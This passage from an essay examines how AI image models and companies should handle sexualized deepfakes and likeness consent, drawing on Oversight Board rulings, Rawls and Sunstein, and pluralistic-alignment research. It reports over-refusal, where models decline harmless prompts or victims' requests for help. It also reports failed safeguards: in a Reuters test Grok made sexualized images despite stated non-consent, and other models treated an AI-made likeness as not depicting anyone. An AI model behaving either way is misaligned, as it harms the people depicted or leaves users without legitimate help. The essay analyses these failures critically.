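A later case showed how much Meta still relied on reports from the person depicted. In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video, apparently made with AI, of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. The woman had already closed her account and didn't report the video herself, but a friend reported it as impersonation. Meta restricted the video to adults but left it up, and told the Board that it had no indication she was a real person.

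The Oversight Board's 2026 decision on the case, *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes*, required Meta to remove the video. The Board also recommended that Meta treat AI-made sexualized impersonation as non-consensual by default. Meta could then remove such a video without a report from the woman it depicts. A performer who had authorized a sexual replica of herself might have to prove it, but that is a much smaller burden than searching the internet for fakes.

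The Board also wanted users to be able to name trusted friends, relatives or associates who could report such images for them. Relatives could report only if the woman had chosen them, a condition that an honor account would not impose. But a person who has no platform account, like the woman in this case, could use the proposal only if she had named someone before leaving.

Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more* reports that only residents of Texas and Florida could select deepfake intimate imagery on a form as a reason for reporting a post. The Board asked Meta to offer this option everywhere. It also repeated its 2024 request to replace the word "derogatory", which Meta had evidently not done. Meta has to respond to these recommendations but doesn't have to adopt them.

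Even if Meta adopted them all, the exploitation policy would cover only near-nudity, sexual activity and sexual poses. The Board had acknowledged in 2024 that cultures differ about what is pornographic, and mentioned the human rights group Witness's example of a deepfake showing a Bangladeshi politician in a bikini. A bikini may count as near-nudity, but the bare head in picture D does not.

### Permission as a product

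Some companies have built consent into a product. OpenAI's Sora app, launched in September 2025, let people record a short video of themselves to create a likeness, which OpenAI called a cameo, and decide who could use it in AI-made scenes. They could later withdraw permission and delete videos that included them.

Dead people could not record a cameo, but users soon made videos of them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Robin Williams's daughter Zelda called videos of her father "disgusting" and "not what he'd want". OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. over what it called "disrespectful depictions", and it announced new policies after actors' unions and Hollywood studios complained about the use of performers' likenesses. A property account would let the heirs decide, but Zelda Williams appealed to her father's wishes, and OpenAI's word "disrespectful" fits honor or dignity better.

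OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the Sora app, but its service terms still mentioned cameos in November. Under those terms, anyone who uploads a video to create a cameo lets OpenAI reproduce, modify and distribute it to operate and promote its services. The settings thus gave people more control over other users than over the company. The Business & Human Rights Centre's *Generative AI companies respond to allegations of prioritising profits* also includes the criticism that controls inside an app don't help people find or challenge fakes elsewhere online.

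### Binker Cosen: consent that is hard to take back

The lawyer Makena Binker Cosen criticizes such products more broadly in *Illusions of Control*, part of the Columbia symposium issue *Deepfakes*. She defines a digital replica as a lasting, reusable system that can produce new speech, images or behavior in a particular person's manner without that person performing. During her symposium talk, her phone rang and a replica of her took over, as she had planned. She had built it cheaply in a few days. Many replicas are useful, for example to people who are losing their voices to illness.

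Binker Cosen follows what happens after someone agrees to be copied. A platform can be careful about obtaining that consent. The video company Synthesia, for instance, requires a live recording in which the person consents. But a platform may also ask to use the recordings to improve its other models, and it might not let users later withdraw that second permission while keeping the replica.

When a user has her replica deleted, the platform typically disables it and sometimes erases the recordings, but the recordings may already have influenced other models. The user usually can't check whether they have. If she sues, she may need internal company evidence to prove her claim, and she usually gets it only after a judge lets the case proceed. Binker Cosen concludes that revocable consent is less a technical guarantee than a promise that depends on the company to keep it.

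Platforms also control how people can use their own replicas. A filter may block a harmless sentence, and a price increase may leave someone unable to afford a voice her work depends on. She usually can't move the replica to a competitor, so if she leaves, she has to build a new one.

This criticism affects the dignity account as well as the property account. Spanish law lets people withdraw consent to a use of their image, but a company can publicly honor the withdrawal while still using models trained on it. But this doesn't make consent the wrong standard. The woman in picture A never agreed to anything, so she has a complaint whether or not consent can be withdrawn.

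### Do the systems follow the rules?

In a test Reuters published in February 2026, nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another to Grok and asked for sexualized versions, telling it that the people shown had not consented. In mid-January, Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 17 of those cases, the reporters had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. In late January, Grok produced sexualized images for 29 of 43 prompts, a drop from 82% to 67% that could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or very similar requests.

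The reporters had in fact agreed to take part, so the test wronged nobody, but it gave Grok every reason to refuse. The result is therefore clearer evidence of a failed safeguard than the Delft study's count of public requests, where consent was often uncertain. It also shows that a ban in a usage policy may have little effect on what a model does.

The other systems did well when the reporters told them that nobody had consented, but ordinary users rarely admit this. Ding and colleagues cite a WIRED report that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to strip women in photographs down to bikinis. Both findings can be true if a refusal depends partly on how much the user discloses.

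A model could ask whether the woman agreed, but the user could lie. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec also told models not to decide whether to refuse by questioning users about their intentions. The company acknowledged that a model often can't tell whether a user has the right to supply material, and it relied partly on monitoring and reports to catch misuse.

*SpecEval* (2025) tested whether models follow their developers' published guidelines. The researchers turned more than 100 guidelines into test prompts for 16 models from six developers, had AI models judge the answers, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. The guidelines covered traits such as empathy and optimism as well as safety, so this figure doesn't measure how often a model would mistreat a real person's likeness. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 Model Spec that its released models did not yet fully reflect the document.

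### When a company rule becomes law

Since December 2, 2026, the EU's ban on "nudification" systems has made part of these rules compulsory. Fines for banned systems are the highest in the AI Act, at up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover (for large companies, whichever is higher). If a model produces images that its company's written rules prohibit, as Grok did in the Reuters test, those rules would be poor evidence of the reasonable preventive measures that the ban requires.

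The ban follows the sexual autonomy account, since whether an image is lawful depends on consent. It doesn't cover the headscarf in picture D, the bribe in picture E or the advertisement in picture F, so companies still decide how to handle those, subject to other laws. The AI Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so in picture C it would apply to the company that supplied the tool but not to the man who used it.

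Neither the ban nor a company's own policy can easily control models that people run on their own computers. Ding and colleagues report that users have adapted open models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux into tens of thousands of variants designed to make intimate images, mostly of women. Some of these variants have no identifiable company behind them, and anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it after a website removes it.

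## Can one refusal policy serve users who disagree about the wrong?

Letting each user's values decide what an AI model makes is a poor way to respect moral disagreement when users ask for pictures of other people. It is sensible for a poem or a diet plan, because the user lives with the result. But the man who asks for picture A gets it, while the woman in it bears the harm and isn't there to object. In nearly all the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed on X, the user wrote about the person in the picture as someone else.

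Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) uses this idea to distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system does what its operator wants, from social alignment, which also counts the costs and benefits for everyone else. A model that makes picture A on request does what the man wants but is badly aligned with society. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also considers a system misaligned if it disproportionately favors the user at society's expense. In a talk summarized by Oxford Talks, the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that developers must be able to justify an AI system to the people it affects.

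The woman's interests therefore count even though she isn't a user. But people who accept this can still disagree about what her interests are. Some will think the man threatens her family's name, and others will think he ignores her right to decide. A company needs one answer to his request, so it needs a rule people can accept without settling that disagreement.

### Agreement without shared reasons

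The American philosopher John Rawls asked how people with different religions and moralities can fairly live under the same laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, he hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which citizens support the same basic principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook. For example, the Catholic Church's Second Vatican Council endorsed religious freedom in 1965 and based it partly on the revealed word of God, but an atheist can support the same freedom without believing in revelation.

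In *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) contrasted such a consensus with a *modus vivendi*, a truce between groups that would each impose their own view if they became strong enough. He argued that a settlement based only on self-interest or group interest can't be stable, because it depends on circumstances that happen to coincide. X's promise to stop Grok from undressing people in images wherever that is illegal was a settlement of this kind, since a change in the law could end it.

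Rawls was writing about constitutions and basic justice, and a refusal policy is neither. A user who dislikes one company's rules can also switch to another model. But the woman in picture A never signed up for anything and can't leave, so her position is a little like that of a citizen under a law she didn't choose.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein begins with particular cases instead of principles. His *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) describes "incompletely theorized agreements," in which people agree on a result and a narrow reason for it but not on any deeper theory. Three people can vote for the same law protecting an endangered species, one out of duty to nature, another because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, and a third because it might yield a medicine.

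One of Sunstein's examples is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. They couldn't agree on how to rank crimes by what offenders deserve, and they had too little evidence to base every sentence on deterrence. They gave up on a general theory and started from the average sentences judges had imposed. A company could similarly start from pictures nearly everyone condemns, such as picture A, and decide harder cases by comparing them with those.

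Sunstein thinks such agreements help people respect one another, because the losers "lose a decision, but not the world". A user who believes in family honor can accept a policy against picture A without conceding that honor is a mistake. But Sunstein also warns that people can agree on a bad rule, and that the commission may have copied old prejudices along with the sentences. A company that relied on past cases could make the same mistake, because courts long treated sexual insults as injuries to a woman's reputation for chastity.

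*Bridging the Gap* (2021) proposes incompletely theorized agreements between people who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about its long-term ones. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) recommends the same approach for aligning models with people who hold different values. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) draws on Ronald Dworkin as well as Sunstein. Dworkin thought that judges should look for the principles that best justify earlier decisions. His approach is more helpful with picture D because, even if everyone agrees about picture A, whether removing a headscarf resembles it depends on why picture A is wrong.

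### What pluralistic alignment can and can't do

Developers usually train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that training on average preferences obscures legitimate differences between groups. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that reflect those differences.

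*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the "Overton window" of opinions that the public considers acceptable, presents every reasonable answer to a question. A steerably pluralistic model can faithfully adopt whichever perspective someone specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would, so if 30% of those people would answer yes, the model gives that answer 30% of the time.

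These definitions suit questions better than requests for pictures. An Overton-pluralistic model can explain several views when a user asks whether picture D is wrong, but if he asks for the picture itself, the model has to make it or refuse. A model steered to adopt the user's perspective gives him the picture, which raises the original problem again.

Matching the model's refusal rate to a population's views would be worse. Suppose 70% of people think a model should refuse picture D, so it refuses 70% of requests for it at random. A man who asked five times would have an 83% chance of getting the picture. Sorensen and colleagues themselves say that randomness is undesirable when a model's behavior needs tight control.

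*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani's (2026) survey of 70 works, adds the question of whose preferences a system should match. They imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% of people choose a certain answer and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages is badly wrong about both but still predicts the correct overall figure of 50%. A model could similarly predict how many people in a country object to picture D but wrongly predict that most of the objectors don't wear headscarves.

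Wu and Bodhwani sort studies by whether they compare a model with a whole population, a country or a smaller group. All three are too large for picture D, because the relevant opinion belongs to one woman.

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people from 30 groups, defined by age, gender and ethnicity, to rate the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-made images together with the requests that produced them. Agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because the researchers had favored images that earlier raters disagreed about. Women tended to give slightly higher harm ratings than men, and Black raters slightly higher ones than white raters. Each person rated how harmful they found an image and how harmful they thought others would find it. Both ratings measure viewers' reactions rather than harm to anyone shown in the image, so a company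 couldn't use them to decide what the woman in picture D is owed.

Pluralism can still improve how a model refuses. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that an AI system should keep real disagreements about values visible instead of agreeing with the user. A model that declines picture D could say that people disagree about whether hair is intimate, and that it is declining because the woman hasn't consented to the edit, which is more honest than falsely claiming that it can't edit hats.

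A company can't justify such a rule just by pointing to how it trained the model. MINT Research's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarizes an argument by the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov that none of three common methods (polling the public, training on human ratings, and training on a written constitution) makes a model's answers legitimate where people reasonably disagree about morality.

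### Eight pictures and four accounts

Two more pictures help compare possible policies. Picture G is a nude that an adult woman asks a model to make of herself and plans to publish. Picture H is a cartoon of the candidate from picture E with his arms in a sack of money, drawn so that nobody could mistake it for a photograph.

The markings in the table are the author's judgments, made by applying each account strictly, without the exceptions that legislators usually add. "Allow" means only that the account gives no reason to refuse. The markings for picture D assume that people around the woman expect her to cover her hair, and those for picture F assume that the advertisement is tasteful.

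| Picture | Honor | Privacy | Dignity | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sexual scene, posted as real | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| B: the same scene, labeled as AI-made | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| C: the same scene, kept private | Allow | Unclear | Refuse | Refuse |
| D: headscarf removed | Refuse | Unclear | Refuse | Refuse |
| E: fabricated bribe | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
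| F: dead actor in an advertisement | Allow | Unclear | Unclear | Refuse |
| G: nude self-portrait | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| H: political cartoon | Unclear | Allow | Allow | Refuse |

All four accounts agree on only two pictures, A and B. At least three agree on five: refusing A, B, D and E, and allowing G. Dignity and property agree on six of the eight pictures, for very different reasons. Honor and privacy agree only on A and B.

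A model can't apply the table row by row, because pictures A, B and C begin with the same request. A policy therefore has to treat all three alike. If the model makes picture C for men who keep it private, it will also make picture A for men who lie about it.

### Five designs

A company could base its policy on these accounts in at least five ways. The table shows what each would do.

| Design | A, B, C | D | E | F | G | H |
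|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse what is wrong on any account | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Refuse only what is wrong on every account | Refuse | Make | Make | Make | Make | Make |
| Require the depicted person's consent, except for obvious political satire | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Make | Make |
| Follow each country's rules | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies |
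| Follow the depicted person's norms where known | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Depends on the actor's wishes | Make | Refuse if he objects |

A company that refuses whatever is wrong under any one of the four accounts would turn down all eight requests. It would still make a birthday card that a friend had approved, but it would let a strict honor code determine what a woman can do with pictures of her own body. It would also refuse the cartoon, because under a strict property account the candidate owns his face. Considering more traditions could only add refusals.

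The opposite design refuses only what is wrong on every account. It refuses A and B, and therefore also C, but makes everything else. Few people would object to any of its refusals. But it would make the picture of the fabricated bribe because the picture exposes nothing private. That would be a misunderstanding of the privacy account, because someone who thinks that privacy doesn't cover bribery isn't recommending forged evidence. A company using this design would also refuse fewer images, and so protect people less, as it consulted more accounts.

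Under a consent rule, the model refuses unless the person shown has agreed. Kirkpatrick defends the basis of this rule, arguing that people have an interest in deciding who does what with their image, even if a particular use causes no harm. With an exception for obvious political satire, the rule goes against five of the 27 definite markings in the first table. Refusing whatever is wrong under at least one account goes against eight, and refusing only what is wrong under every account goes against ten. These counts depend on the author's markings and give an advertisement as much weight as a sexual scene, so the reasons for the five mismatches are more informative. In three, the account merely gives no reason to refuse, as with honor and picture C. The other two are real conflicts, over whether honor forbids the self-portrait and whether property forbids the cartoon.

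The consent rule can't sensibly cover every picture, because a child would then need written permission to put her grandmother on the moon. If a company limits the rule to intimate, deceptive or commercial pictures, it has to decide whether picture D is intimate. It could avoid that decision by requiring consent before the model removes or replaces any clothing on a real person, including headwear. The rule wouldn't depend on the person's religion, so it would also protect a woman who covers her head because of chemotherapy. The drawback is that the model would sometimes refuse harmless edits, such as taking a baseball cap off a user's brother.

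Rules set by country seem to respect cultural differences, and a company has to obey local law. But *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the law can vary even within one country. US federal law doesn't cover the tools that people use to make intimate fakes. Minnesota forbids the owner of a website or app to let users undress an identifiable person in images, unless doing so takes substantial skill. Texas prohibits developing or distributing an AI system only if the sole intent is to make such material. England and Wales punish people who create intimate image generators.

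The user and the depicted person may also live in different places. If the user's location determines the rule, an Australian woman loses the protection of Australia's rule on religious clothing whenever the user is in Texas. If her location determines it, the model has to find out where she lives. A national rule can also favor a country's majority over the person in the picture. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) cites a count of 67 countries that criminalize consensual same-sex activity, and argues that developers can't find a neutral middle position on such questions. Two men who asked for a romantic portrait of themselves might get it in one country and be refused in another, though neither man objects to it. A better use of local rules is to add protection for depicted people, as Australia's rule does, to a minimum that applies everywhere.

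Following the depicted person's own norms gives the best reason for refusing picture D, since she is the one who covers her hair. It also works well for the dead actor if he left instructions. But a person's norms can be hard to learn. A photograph shows that a woman is wearing a scarf, but a model that guessed her beliefs from her name or skin color would be stereotyping her. A company could let people register their wishes, but they would probably have to give it a picture of their face so the model could recognize them. The policy also needs an exception for political images, or candidates could use it to block cartoons of themselves.

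The last design works better as part of a consent rule than as a replacement for one. The company should follow the woman's wishes about intimate pictures if it knows them, and if it doesn't, it can treat the scarf she is wearing as a reason to ask.

### Uneven refusals across languages

A company may apply a single written policy unevenly, because models judge and refuse differently in different languages. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave 13 language models moral dilemmas in English and Chinese and separately varied the language the models had to use to explain their answers. The language of the explanation accounted for about twice as much variation in the models' judgments as the language of the dilemma. A user might therefore change a model's judgment by asking for the reasoning in another language.

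Refusals can differ even more. According to *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. About 62% of the refusals involved race or ethnicity. Gemini refused none in either language. *IndicSafe* (2026), which tests models in South Asian languages, reports that one small Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. Grok 3 and GPT-4o had the lowest refusal rates for harmless prompts.

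These differences are more likely to come from developers applying safety training unevenly across languages than from respect for local values. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), which gives this explanation, found that two models refused more often to translate or otherwise process criminal rulings when the instruction was in the same language as the ruling. Nothing suggests that Swahili speakers want a more permissive model than English speakers do, or that Punjabi speakers want a model that refuses most of the time.

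Some of the measured variation may be measurement error. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that refusals in Farsi were often indirect, beginning with an explanation instead of "I cannot", and that the AI model judging the answers often missed them. It suggests that the training data may reflect a norm that blunt refusals are impolite.

Other evidence points to more consistency. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that each model's refusals of politically sensitive content were similar whichever country the content concerned. *PowerBench* (2026) cites a study in which models developed in China refused questions about Chinese politics more often in Chinese than in English. But in its own tests, which didn't concern Chinese politics, models refused requests in Chinese about as often as the average for eight languages.

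All of these studies tested text, so they can't show whether a man could get picture D more easily by asking in another language, but the possibility is serious. *PowerBench* also cites a 2024 finding that four models produced unsafe content more often in every other language tested than in English. The woman in the picture has the same complaint whatever language he asks in, so a company should test its image rules in all the languages its users speak.

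### Is consent just one more tradition?

Critics can object that a consent rule isn't neutral, because it assumes that individuals have authority over their own images. Kirkpatrick describes the wrong as disrespect for personal autonomy, and autonomy is a liberal idea. Rawls himself thought even the liberalism of Kant or John Stuart Mill was too contested to impose on a whole society.

A consent rule requires the model to refuse if the woman hasn't agreed and to make the picture if she has. The objection is strong against the second requirement. Someone who believes in honor can easily accept the first, since a stranger who publishes a sexual picture of a woman also injures her family, but may reject the second, because the woman's agreement to picture G doesn't protect her relatives' standing. The overlapping consensus therefore supports refusing pictures that nobody authorized, but not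 making every picture that someone did.

Companies can therefore compromise by refusing unauthorized intimate pictures everywhere and deciding separately whether to allow consensual ones. The woman who asks for picture G can take it herself, so a company that bans all nudity doesn't wrong her in the way that the man wrongs the woman in picture A. But if a company makes sexual pictures for consenting adults, it shouldn't let a woman's relatives veto hers.

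Some defenders of honor will reject even this compromise, because they think a father's permission should be enough or his objection final. Neither Rawls nor Sunstein would require a company to accommodate them. Rawls limited his consensus to people who accept one another as free and equal, and Sunstein thought it right to challenge commitments that deny the basic dignity of all human beings. *Align AI to Our Aspirations* argues more bluntly that developers should openly defend some commitments as non-pluralistic. Defending the consent rule this way is more honest than calling it neutral, and it fits the wish of the women Chayn interviewed to make the decision themselves.

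If the company refused every image that is wrong on any of the four accounts, everyone would be held to the strictest tradition's standards. Under a consent rule, by contrast, a woman with strict standards of modesty controls pictures of herself, but she can't stop her neighbors from authorizing pictures of themselves in swimsuits.

### Consent that a model can't check

A model receives a request and perhaps a photograph, and neither proves that the person depicted agreed to the image. A rule requiring consent could therefore let through users who lie about having it and turn away honest users who have no proof.

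In *Consent as Continuing Governance*, Ren (2026) tested how versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi handle consent when they receive a record of it. The models received pictures of Ren's own face, along with requests from invented companies that wanted to use it in a conference program or a skincare advertisement. A written record showed whether the person had agreed, refused, agreed only to another use or withdrawn permission. Some requests had no record, only a note claiming that "she told us verbally that it is fine".

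In the first experiment, Ren told the systems that any use needed valid permission for that purpose. They allowed all 60 authorized requests in the main test and none of the 540 unauthorized ones across the whole experiment. Without that rule, they wrote the requested advertising material in 12 of 75 unauthorized cases. ChatGPT wrote nine of these, each with a warning about the missing permission. No system wrote the material when the person had refused or withdrawn consent.

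A second experiment found a more worrying failure, in which the systems allowed the use in 5 of 30 cases when no permission was on record and Ren added a note about the picture's origin. They allowed it in 8 of 30 when Ren also wrote that the company owned the image file's copyright. In all 13 cases, the picture was an AI-made likeness of Ren, and the systems reasoned that an AI-generated image didn't show a real person. A man could exploit the same mistake by uploading an existing deepfake of a woman and asking for changes. The mistake also shows why a company shouldn't treat ownership of a file as permission to use the face in it.

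Ren's study used one person's face and tested decisions or written briefs, not images. The systems also didn't have to detect a forged record. The results suggest that current models can follow a consent rule if the company states it clearly, but not that they can find out who consented.

Sometimes a model can't determine whether there is anyone to ask. Mai and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify how closely an AI-made face must resemble someone before that person counts as identifiable. Face-matching software also rates resemblance differently than people do. This matters less for picture A, which starts from the woman's photograph, than for a scene a user builds from a written description.

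The best reply is to require the person who wants the picture to show consent. Without evidence of consent, the model can refuse to make an intimate picture of someone who looks real. For picture G, the company can ask for a live recording, as Synthesia already does for its replicas. The woman gives up some privacy by making the recording, and the request may put her off, but she can decide whether the picture is worth it. If the company takes the man's word for it, the woman in picture A has no such choice.

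A model can also ask for proof of permission instead of refusing. In Ren's main test, ChatGPT asked for verification in 23 of the 24 cases where permission was missing or unconfirmed, while Gemini, Qwen and Kimi mostly blocked those requests. Both responses protect the person depicted, but asking gives an honest user a way to continue.

### Satire, reporting and victims who need help

Over-refusal means declining harmless or valuable requests. *OVERT* (2025) tested five leading image models on requests that sound risky but aren't, and found widespread over-refusal. *PowerBench* notes that in earlier tests, language models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more safe ones. A company that trains its model to be very cautious about real people may therefore make it refuse the cartoon as well as the fake bribe.

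The satire exception deals with part of this problem. A cartoonist can draw the candidate with his arms in a sack of money, and a columnist can accuse him of corruption in words. But a reporter who has proved that the bribe took place might want a realistic reconstruction, and the candidate will never consent to it. An obviously drawn illustration conveys the same facts without adding another convincing fake. Some satire loses its force if it can't look real, so the consent rule will weaken that satire unless it includes an exception for clearly labeled political fakes that aren't sexual.

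Over-refusal can also harm victims. After finding picture A online, the woman may ask a chatbot to write a removal notice describing it, or ask an image model to cover her body before she shows the picture to her lawyer. A crude filter could reject both requests because they involve a sexual picture of a real person.

Experiments with text suggest that models can refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models on such requests, with and without an opening line about work for a supreme court. Adding the line raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate for French prompts on sexual topics from 9% to 56%. Qwen 3's rate stayed close to zero, so the problem isn't inevitable. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) studied models that refused to remove the hate from hateful text, and found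 substantially more of these refusals in Spanish. A model that won't cover a naked body because the picture contains one would be making a similar mistake.

A company can reduce these errors by basing refusals on what the model would add to a picture, not on the picture's subject. Picture A adds a sexual scene that the woman never agreed to. A removal notice adds no picture, and covering her body removes the exposure. The company should test these requests for help as carefully as the ones it wants its model to refuse, because a woman who has just found the picture may not know how to rephrase her request if the model refuses it.
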